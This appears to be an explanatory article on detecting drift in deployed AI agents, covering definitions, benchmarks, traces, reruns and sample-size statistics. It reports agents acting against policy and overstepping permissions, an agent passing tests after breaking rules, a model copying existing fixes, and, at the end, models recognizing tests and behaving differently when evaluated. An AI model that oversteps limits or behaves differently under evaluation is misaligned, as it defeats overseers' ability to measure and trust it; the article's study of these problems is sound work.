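# Monitoring deployed AI agents for drift, and what benchmarks and trace inspection miss

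## What a deployed agent consists of and how it is tested and watched

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools and reacting to the results. Companies use agents to write code, update databases and deal with customers. Before release, developers usually try an agent on a set of test tasks and judge from the score whether it is good enough. The released agent then works for months, during which the supplier might replace the model, an engineer might edit the instructions, a database might get a new format, or customers might begin to ask for something else. These changes are called drift. Some are harmless, but others can make the agent's work worse without producing an error message.

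Monitoring is meant to detect them, but the field is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It reports wide agreement that released systems need monitoring, but few validated methods and no settled vocabulary.

### A refund request, step by step

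An online shop might deploy an agent to handle refund requests. In this example, the shop has a written policy, a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. These are the same parts as in the shop from *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a test for customer-service agents.

A customer writes that a water bottle leaks and asks for a refund. The harness, meaning all the software around the model, builds a prompt from the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions, including the refund policy), a description of each tool, and the customer's message. The model first returns a structured request to call a tool that looks up the order. The harness makes the call, adds the result (delivered, paid by credit card) to the prompt, and calls the model again. The model then asks the customer to confirm. After the customer confirms,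 the model requests another tool call, which takes the order number, the item number and the payment method and sets the order to "return requested". With that result in the prompt, the model writes its closing message. The whole sequence, from request to final result, is one run.

A standard agent has few other parts. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models in a loop of this kind with a limit of ten rounds. Problems arise because a standard agent keeps the facts of the case in the prompt, mixed in with everything else. As Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *LedgerAgent*, the model has to work out the state of the case again at every step from a growing pile of policy text, messages and tool results, so it can fetch the right record and still act against it.

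In one of Uddin and colleagues' test runs, a passenger demanded the cancellation of a basic economy ticket. The agent had fetched the booking, which showed no insurance and a booking date outside the 24-hour limit, so the airline's policy required a refusal. The model requested the cancellation anyway, and only a separate check that the researchers had put in front of the tool stopped it. The refund agent runs the same risk. Its return tool may reject a card that is not on the customer's profile, but unless someone has also programmed in the return deadline, that rule appears only in the prompt.

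### Parts that can change after release

Nobody has to retrain the model for the refund agent to start behaving differently. At least eight parts can change on their own:

- The model version. Operators often rent a model and call it by name, and a name can point to something new overnight. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" on November 24, 2026, and will keep updating it regularly. It recommends other models for production use. A shop can choose a fixed version, but not forever: OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for old models, in one case six months after the notice.
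- The system prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep its replies short in April 2026. It withdrew the instruction four days later because, together with other prompt edits, it had hurt the quality of the code.
- Default settings. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium in order to shorten waiting times.
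- Context handling, that is, what the harness keeps in the prompt as a conversation grows or sits idle. Once a Claude Code session had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the model's older reasoning on every later turn. In the shop, a customer who came back after lunch would meet an agent with no record of why it had offered a replacement.
- Tools and their data. Databases move, data formats change and tool libraries get updates, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). If the shop's order table starts to list prices without tax, every refund comes out too small and no tool reports an error.
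- Memory, meaning notes that the agent stores in one run and reads in another. Among the risks listed in *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark about memory, is an agent with stored cases of full refunds for lost parcels that extends the practice to customers who signed for the goods.
- Serving software, the programs that run the model on the supplier's computers. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the causes of worse answers were misrouted requests, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug.
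- The users. Customers write differently at Christmas, or copy a form of words from a forum because it got someone else a refund.

The shop controls only part of this list. It can log every edit to its own prompt and tools, but the supplier controls the serving software and, in the end, the model, and nobody announces a change in what customers want. So even a careful log of known changes cannot replace measuring what the agent does.

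### Benchmarks, traces and monitoring

Developers have three main ways of finding out how an agent is doing. They overlap in practice, but they grew out of different questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to measure how well an agent can do tasks of that kind. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the required figures. Checking the messages alone would not be enough, because an agent can write that a refund is on its way when no refund exists. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy by issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

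Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a sample test in which an agent handles a refund. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) rates the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation. Developers run such tests mainly before release. Anthropic also advises teams to keep running the tasks that an agent has mastered, so that a falling score reveals drift.

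A trace is the stored record of one run, including its model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and timings. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the records of a refund that failed in less than a second. The policy check found the customer eligible for a refund of 1,299 because of a defective product. It passed on the explanation in a field named "reason", but the refund service expected "refund_reason_code" and rejected the request. The records show that the fault occurred one step before the refund call, which anyone who saw only the final error would have blamed.

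Monitoring here means continuously measuring live traffic to answer a question posed by Rao and colleagues: "Does the system continue to work as intended?" Each week, the shop could track the share of requests that end in a refund, the average refund, the number of tool calls per run and the number of customers who write again about the same order. Much of this data comes from the traces that engineers read one at a time, but a monitor compares thousands of them across weeks.

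These measurements concern real customers, unlike a benchmark's, but nobody has written down the right outcomes in advance to check them against. A benchmark specifies, for example, that the bottle should go back to the warehouse and that the customer should get $54.04. Anthropic counts the lack of known right outcomes among the weaknesses of production monitoring, along with noisy signals and problems that have already reached users by the time anyone sees them.

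### The same request, different results

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. Two runs on the same request can therefore differ at any word, and the difference tends to grow because each word becomes input for everything after it. On Monday the refund agent looks up the order first and arranges the return. On Tuesday the same agent, unchanged, starts by asking what is wrong with the bottle, the customer mentions liking the blue one better, and the conversation turns to an exchange.

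Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the size of this effect on software repair. They ran three models in two harnesses on the same 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature is the parameter that controls how random the model's sampling is. An unchanged agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten rounds was used. Results still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory remove all randomness. The remaining variation came from rounding in the arithmetic and from the way servers group requests, both of which change from run to run.

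An average over 500 tasks smooths out most of the variation, and a customer with one request gets no benefit from the smoothing. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts, averaged over tasks. If a tester runs a task *n* times and sees *c* successes, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

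An agent that succeeds in four of five runs thus scores 6/10, or 60%, for *k* = 2. The score falls quickly as *k* grows. For example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

In 2026, agents built on capable models still often failed to repeat their successes. Uddin and colleagues ran standard agents four times on each retail task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent built on Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5% of individual runs but solved only 24.6% of the tasks in all four. For GLM-5, the figures were 61.0% and 26.3%. If the Kimi K2.5 agent had the same 57.5% chance of success on every task, it would have solved just 11% of them all four times. The actual figure is higher because the agent's chance of success varies by task: it handles some requests almost every time, fails others almost every time, and gets mixed results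 on the rest.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Sonnet model that attempted each of 87 tasks five times. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Nearly a quarter of the variation in the recorded scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and a minority of the tasks accounted for most of that. Testers can separate differences between tasks from chance variation within a task only by running each task several times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) bases its estimates on repeated runs of this kind.

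Yagubyan ran each of 19 office tasks ten times per model, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for their arguments. The final wording matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases. Variation in wording and arguments was not associated with failure, but variation in the choice and order of tools was: 90.2% of runs were correct where the tool sequence was stable and 61.2% where it was not. These numbers are rough because there were so few tasks, but they suggest that the shop can ignore differences in how an apology is worded and should look harder at a run that skips the order lookup.

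It is unclear whether stronger models behave more consistently. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released up to mid-2026, five times per task. All of them had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The measure may partly explain this result, because it rates a task that an agent always fails as perfectly consistent, which inflates the scores of weak agents.

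*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its agents tried to diagnose each software fault three times with a weaker model, Luna, and three times with a stronger one, Sol. The two models solved nearly the same cases at least once. But the share of cases solved in some attempts and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so the stronger model's main advantage here was consistency. Luna's three passes in one harness, Codex, scored 62%, 69% and 76% with nothing changed between them. If an operator had edited the system prompt between the best pass and the worst, they could reasonably have blamed the edit for the 14-point drop.

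## What counts as drift

The three Codex passes that scored 62%, 69% and 76% came from one unchanged agent, so a lower score alone is not drift. A definition of drift has to refer to the average score the agent would get if it attempted the same work many times.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of task $x$ among the tasks that arrive at time $t$, and $q_t(x)$ the expected score of a run on that task. Quality at time $t$ is then

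$$Q_t=\sum_x p_t(x)\,q_t(x),\qquad q_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[s_t(x,R)\mid A_t,E_t\right].$$

Here $R$ is a run, whose course is partly random. $A_t$ is the agent, including its harness, memory and the software that serves the model. $E_t$ is the agent's environment, such as the databases behind its tools, and $s_t$ is the standard the operator uses to judge a run. Drift can begin in any of these four.

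| What changes | In the refund shop | Older name |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks ($p$) | More customers write about lost parcels | Data drift, covariate shift, virtual drift |
| Agent ($A$) | The supplier replaces the model | None in common use |
| Surroundings ($E$) | The order table starts to list prices without tax | Usually concept drift |
| Standard ($s$) | The shop cuts the return deadline from 30 days to 14 | Concept drift |

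The older names come from work on predictive models such as spam filters, which receive an input $X$ and guess the right answer $y$. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define concept drift between two dates as any difference in how inputs and right answers occur together:

$$\exists X:\; p_{t_0}(X,y)\neq p_{t_1}(X,y).$$

Because $p(X,y)=p(X)\,p(y\mid X)$, a change in the joint distribution can come from either factor. Gama and colleagues give the example of a program that picks out property news for someone looking for an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the articles read differently but the same ones remain relevant, which is a change in $p(X)$. If the reader buys a home and starts to plan a holiday, the right answers for the same articles change. This is a change in $p(y\mid X)$, or "real" concept drift. Usage varies a good deal.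 Gama and colleagues list four meanings of "virtual drift", while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) calls both kinds of change "concept drift". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) adds the word "pure" when only the inputs change.

Neither factor includes the model. In the older setting, the predictor stays fixed until its owner retrains it, while the world around it changes. A deployed agent can itself change, so the definition needs to cover drift in the agent separately. Drift in the agent's surroundings can also be deliberate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable routines that agents store as "skills", notes that an attacker could break a skill without modifying it, by changing the conditions it relies on.

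An agent's quality can also change because the standard for a correct action changes. When the shop shortens its return deadline, a refund that would have been correct in May is an error in June. Updating the model judge that scores the agent may also change the recorded scores, but it doesn't change the agent's quality, because customers still receive the same refunds. The closest term in the older literature is "criterion drift", which *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses for changes that come from the algorithm's choices and not from the data.

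Gama and colleagues distinguish sudden, gradual and recurring drift. A switch to a new model happens overnight, stored notes build up over weeks, and Christmas customers return every December. The best baseline for December may therefore be the previous December rather than the previous month.

### How the task mix misleads

Suppose the refund agent scores 0.9 on easy requests and 0.6 on hard ones, and that 80% of requests are easy. Its average is

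$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=0.84.$$

After Christmas the mix of requests moves to 50/50 and the average falls to 0.75. The agent is still as good as before on both kinds of request, so undoing last week's prompt edit would not raise the average.

The opposite case is easier to miss. Quality on easy requests falls to 0.85 while the mix moves to 95/5:

$$0.95\times0.85+0.05\times0.6=0.8375.$$

The weekly average hardly changes, but if the score is the share of requests handled correctly, the agent now gets 50 more of every 1,000 easy requests wrong.

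Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two effects by changing one thing at a time. They compare the old and new quality on a common mix, which weights each kind of task in proportion to $p\,p'/(p+p')$, where $p$ and $p'$ are its shares before and after. The weight is large only for tasks that are frequent in both periods. In the second case above, the common mix is about 92% easy and 8% hard. Moving from the old mix to the common mix at the old quality adds 3.5 points, switching to the new quality subtracts 4.6, and moving to the new mix adds 0.9. The three changes nearly cancel out, but the 4.6-point loss occurs with the mix held fixed, so something other than the mix has got worse.

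The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and it is right 70% of the time there but 61% of the time in Maryland. If the only difference is that Maryland has more people who are hard to predict, the owner can give such people more weight in the West Virginia data. If similar people have different job prospects in Maryland, the owner may have to collect new data.

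Whether a change counts as drift in the tasks or drift in the agent depends partly on how much detail the operator has recorded about the tasks. If the operator doesn't know which requests are hard, a rush of hard ones looks exactly like a decline in the agent.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) notes that many shifts leave a model's performance unchanged and that some improve it. Drift is harmful when it lowers quality by the operator's standard. The fall to 0.75 is harmful drift even though the agent is not at fault. So is the decline on easy requests, which does not show in the average.

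### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. One task was to say whether a number is prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 no longer produced the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for. Its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March, and it called almost every number composite.

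Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to the study's first version in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The study had tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both models were guessing.

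The revised study included composites and still found a large drop. The two results are compatible because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas the revision drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, including numbers like 16,450, which the March version recognized as composite from its last digit. So the choice of test numbers largely determined whether the March model looked competent, much as the task mix determines the refund agent's average.

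Their other objection is that Chen and colleagues had shown a change in behaviour, but not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies do not repeat for each update. Cheaper fine-tuning then affects which of those capabilities a given prompt brings out. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported that slightly different prompts were enough to bring out the same capability.

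The study's results on programming support them. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March.

An operator, however, has to care about behaviour. $A_t$ includes the harness, and a harness that ran GPT-4's output directly would have lost four-fifths of its working programs in June, while one that stripped the marks first would have had a third more. The same update would have been harmful drift for one customer and an improvement for the other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can break products built on the model, and that the users of those products will take little comfort in knowing the capability still exists. Capability matters mostly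 for the repair, since a new prompt can bring out an ability that the model still has. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

How much ChatGPT changed also depended on the test. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT on questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals, and Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were below 5%. A stable average can also hide many changed answers. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points between March and June, although 27.9% of its answers changed.

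In one recent experiment, a model changed while its behaviour stayed the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. One of them could reason before answering. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on they looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. By the definition above, an operator who left reasoning on would have seen no harmful drift for most of that range. If the operator later turned it off to save money, quality would fall at once, and the operator would blame only the setting. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often suppliers' updates have such effects.

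### What drift is easily confused with

Random variation is the most common source of confusion. Testers can measure it by comparing an agent with itself, which Kaplan calls a null test. Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey. When they ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% differed. Without the repeat runs, nobody could tell how much of that 27% was chance. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, treat variation between runs and change over time as separate testing problems. Researchers have studied change over time far less. Only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed were mainly about whether test evidence stays valid over time.

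A fault may also have been there since launch. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often agents overstep their permissions and calls this the "drift rate". Over four rounds of runs, the rate had a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model. An error rate that steady is a standing defect, and a monitor that compares this month with last month will miss it. Drift can also improve a faulty agent, as in Chen and colleagues' test of an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With the March version of GPT-4, the agent got only 1.2% right. In one case the model had found the answer, but the harness could not read the reply because it was in the wrong format. With the June version, the agent got 37.8% right.

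A single bad action is not drift. Gama and colleagues class a one-off deviation as an outlier, which requires no adjustment. If the refund agent pays one customer twice, the shop should correct the payment, but one error is little evidence that the agent is changing. A rise in double payments from one a month to one a day is stronger evidence. Some authors use "drift" for events within a single run. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines it as the point where a run leaves every acceptable path to its goal. *Agent Drift* (2026) covers longer periods and distinguishes outputs that stray from the task, worsening coordination between agents, and new patterns of action. Its categories come from 342 projected cases, not from observed agents.

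Useful adaptation is the hardest case to distinguish from drift. A refund agent with a memory might begin to look up every order before asking the customer anything, and its tool calls would differ from last month's for a good reason. In *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents while they work, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose an indicator to tell such adaptation from drift. It keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent should call different tools to arrange an exchange than to issue a refund. Each baseline records how often tool calls and other events occur, and their typical sequences. The indicator compares recent behaviour under the same goal with this baseline, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two frequency distributions are. If the agent declares a new goal, the system adopts a new baseline only when the agent's actions and outside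 information fit the declaration.

This should prevent false alarms when an agent's goal legitimately changes, but it cannot determine whether a change under the same goal is good or bad. If half of an agent's tool calls are order lookups and half are policy checks, a move to 60/40 produces the same divergence whichever tool is used more. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that may reorder its priorities because new intelligence has come in or because it has misread the commander's intent. The output looks the same either way, so to judge the change, someone has to find out what prompted it or how it turned out.

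The evidence for the indicator is also thin. Wang and colleagues tested the whole framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, with traces written by a language model. The 99.81% detection rate combines every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure how well the drift indicator works.

### Agents that were never stable

An agent that solves a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday can still have a stable chance of success, just as a die has a fixed average even though each throw is unpredictable. An agent with a 57.5% success rate has drifted if its chances of success fall to 50%, though the variation in its results makes the fall harder to see.

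The objection is stronger for agents with memory. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that retains information becomes a different test object from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Freezing the memory would keep the test object fixed, but it would also remove a capability the operator wanted the agent for. An agent with memory may never have had a stable period to use as a baseline.

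Drift still has a meaning here, because the definition needs only two dates, without a stable period before them. Testers can also separate the effects of the agent's memory from those of its other parts. Richard and colleagues suggest fixing the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory, then running the same task repeatedly to measure ordinary variation. If the shop repeats this in June with the memory from March, any change beyond that variation must come from something other than the memory. If it then swaps in the June memory and the results get worse, the stored notes caused the decline.

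Neither comparison shows whether the agent was reliable in March. To judge that, the shop needs a fixed requirement, such as allowing no more than 2% of refunds to break its policy. It can then identify an agent that has been unreliable since its first day.

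## What a benchmark score can say about later behaviour

An agent's benchmark score from before release is often the only record of how well it first worked. How well that score predicts the agent's behaviour months later depends partly on the benchmark's purpose. HELM and BIG-bench, two large collections from 2022, were designed to compare models and to predict what future models could do. Neither was designed to track one product over time.

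### HELM, BIG-bench and AgentBench

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University built the benchmark HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022) by first mapping out what one might want to measure and then choosing the part they had the resources to measure. HELM has 42 scenarios, each combining a task, a domain and a language, such as summarizing English news. On the 16 core scenarios, the team measured up to seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The other 26 scenarios target particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

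Liang and colleagues built HELM to compare models fairly. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that average to 96.0%. They gave every model the same kind of prompt because differences in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

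Anyone could submit a task to BIG-bench, with an explanation of why the ability it tested mattered, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. The collection grew to 204 tasks, according to *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026). Its makers wanted to find abilities that narrower tests missed and to extrapolate to larger models. Human experts also worked through the tasks, which gave a baseline. Researchers later created BIG-Bench Hard from 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes.

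By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced all 23 of its tasks. Some of the old tasks had shortcuts. In one, which asked models to recognize shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the commands included exactly three lines.

Both groups called their collection a "living benchmark", but neither collection is growing much now. HELM became a software framework with a family of leaderboards, including *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025). HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the code, but nobody adds new evaluations to the leaderboards. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the original BIG-bench code in March 2025, the code had not changed since July 2024. Its successor,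 BIG-Bench Extra Hard, is still in use. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) relied on it in September 2026.

*AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 models as agents in eight environments, including a Linux command line, a database and a web shop. In some of them, such as the command line and the database, the score is the share of tasks the agent completes. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (February 2026) still used several of these environments.

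### The case against the stored score

Pandey's complaint about all of these benchmarks is that they are episodic. They test a system once under controlled conditions, while a deployed agent keeps running as its model, prompts and data change. Mirto and colleagues make a similar point about classical software testing, which treats correctness as something settled before release. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

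1. A benchmark score describes a fixed set of tasks, one configuration of the agent and one date.
2. Deployment changes at least one of these.
3. So the stored score cannot register the change.

A benchmark score describes one configuration, which includes the model, the harness and the test machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared setups with more and less computing power on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found that scores differed by up to 6 percentage points. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found a larger effect on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. In 63% of its successful repairs, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

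A score can still be evidence about tasks outside the test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmark tasks as random draws from a larger population, and generalizing from a score depends on that assumption. If the refund shop had drawn its test tasks at random from its March requests, and the tests reproduced its real tools, the score would be a fair estimate of the agent's performance on all of March's requests. A HELM score doesn't support the same kind of estimate, because HELM's scenarios weren't drawn from any one shop's requests.

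The second step has to mean that something affecting quality changes, because it is trivially true if a new date counts as a change. Such changes seem to happen often, even while the model's name stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Williams and colleagues caution that edits to the system prompt contributed to this, but for an operator an edited prompt is also a change in the agent.

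Old measurements can be good forecasts. Williams and colleagues tried to predict 20 misbehaviour rates for a new model, GPT-5.4. One baseline they compared their method with assumed that the previous model's rates would continue. Their method did not beat this baseline overall, because nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The previous model's rates came from live traffic, so the result is not evidence that old benchmark scores forecast well.

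A benchmark score cannot reflect changes in an agent's behaviour after the test, but the same is true of any stored measurement, including last month's monitoring report. Detecting later changes requires someone to measure again. Whether rerunning the same benchmark would be enough remains an open question.

Pandey thinks it would not. The paper describes seven ways production systems fail and rates how well several standard metrics and benchmarks detect them. By these ratings, all of the metrics and benchmarks miss four of the failures and detect the other three only partially or late. The examples are short accounts of unnamed systems, so they make it plausible that such failures occur but don't show how common they are.

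### What a rerun can register

The natural reply is to run the benchmark again every week. Rao and colleagues also call for repeated testing after release. In the notation used above for quality, a rerun at time $t$ measures

$$B_t=\sum_x p^{B}(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^{B}(x,R)\mid A_t,E^{B}\right].$$

The superscript $B$ marks what the benchmark holds fixed: its task mix, scoring rule and environment. Only the agent, $A_t$, still depends on time. Rerunning the benchmark can therefore detect changes in the agent if the tasks exercise the part that changed.

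If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model, the weekly score will probably show the change. If the live order table starts to list prices without tax, the agent still passes because the test database keeps the old format. A rush of lost parcels does not affect the score either, because the test customers still complain about water bottles. Memory is part of the agent, but a test that starts every run with an empty memory will not show the effect of bad notes stored since March. Tests can miss even a fault in the harness. Tests that run without a pause would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that appeared after an hour idle.

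In one of Pandey's cases, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out occasionally, and the system fell back on cached or default values that had the right format but lacked important fields. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. A benchmark whose tools always work cannot reproduce this kind of failure.

The shop can close some of these gaps by copying the current database into the test, loading the agent's current memory and adding tasks about lost parcels. It then has to keep all three up to date, including parts nobody suspects have changed.

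A benchmark can also become unreliable while the agent stays the same. Stanford CRFM warns that HELM scenarios may break because they rely on outside services that can change. A test machine with less memory can lower an agent's score. Contamination, where models have seen the tasks or their solutions before the test, can raise scores, and it is part of why OpenAI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified. After an agent switches to a model that has seen the answers, its score might rise while customers notice no improvement, or even a decline.

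Within these limits, reruns work well. Kübler and colleagues ran open models on up to 25,282 benchmark questions, then changed how the models were served and ran the questions again. Repeating the same command changed the outcome on 1.3% of questions but left accuracy almost the same. When they stored some of a small Llama model's intermediate results at lower precision to save memory, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this bad would occur less than once in 50,000 tries.

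The benchmark score of a compressed version of a larger Llama model fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The same version scored much higher in other serving software, which pointed to a bug in the first program. An operator who rents a model would get no notice of a change like this, but rerunning the benchmark would catch it.

### How many tasks a rerun needs

Small declines take a lot of tasks to detect. Suppose the refund agent's true success rate on its test tasks falls from 70% to 67%. The shop wants an 80% chance of noticing and accepts a 5% false alarm rate (in a two-sided test). If it compares two versions on separate samples of tasks, each version needs about

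$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.67\times0.33)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}760$$

tasks. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Halving the decline the shop wants to detect would roughly quadruple the number of tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks is much cheaper. Kübler and colleagues use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which ignores every task on which the two versions agree. Among the rest, it compares the tasks that went from pass to fail with those that went from fail to pass. If quality is unchanged, the two kinds should be about equally common. With $\phi$ as the share of tasks that change outcome and $\delta$ as the fall in the success rate,

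$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,(\phi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

If 10% of tasks change outcome, 6.5% for the worse and 3.5% for the better, the shop needs about 860 tasks.

The 10% is typical of the compressed models in Kübler and colleagues' experiments, which mostly answered single questions with randomness turned down. Agents' results vary more from run to run. The Kimi K2.5 agent described earlier succeeded in 57.5% of single runs but completed only 24.6% of tasks in all four attempts. The 32.9-point gap must come from tasks it completed in some attempts and failed in others. It can complete each of these at most three times in four, so they make up at least 44% of all tasks, and two attempts at one of them have different outcomes at least half the time. At least 22% of tasks would therefore change outcome between two runs of an unchanged agent. At that rate, the shop needs about 1,900 tasks.

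In the worst case, the agent has the same chance of success on every task, so 43% of tasks change outcome and the required number is back at 3,760. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents operate business software, found the most variation between runs on complex tasks that span several applications, because an early difference has more steps to grow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to measure this variation on their own tasks before drawing conclusions from a difference of a few points.

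Few shops have 1,900 test tasks. With 100 tasks run once per version, and 22% of them changing outcome, the shop could reliably detect only a fall of about 13 points or more. It could instead run each task 19 times with each version. That would detect the 3-point fall on those 100 tasks but give little evidence about other tasks.

The shop can also run fewer tasks by dropping those whose outcome never changes. Kübler and colleagues ran a small model ten times on 12,032 exam questions with some randomness added, and 5,604 questions gave the same outcome every time. The remaining questions still captured between 86% and 89% of the changes in outcome that two compressed versions of the model produced. The shop should still keep some tasks that its agent always passes, because a serious fault would show up in those too.

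The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single comparison. A team that repeats the test every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. Continuous checking needs tests designed for repeated use.

### When the model recognizes the test

Relying on a rerun also means assuming that the agent behaves in the test as it does with customers. Models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they do.

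Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognize. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs, some from tests and some from real ChatGPT conversations, and asked it which were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

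Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not have been thinking about it during the run. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found none in tests of ability, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks.

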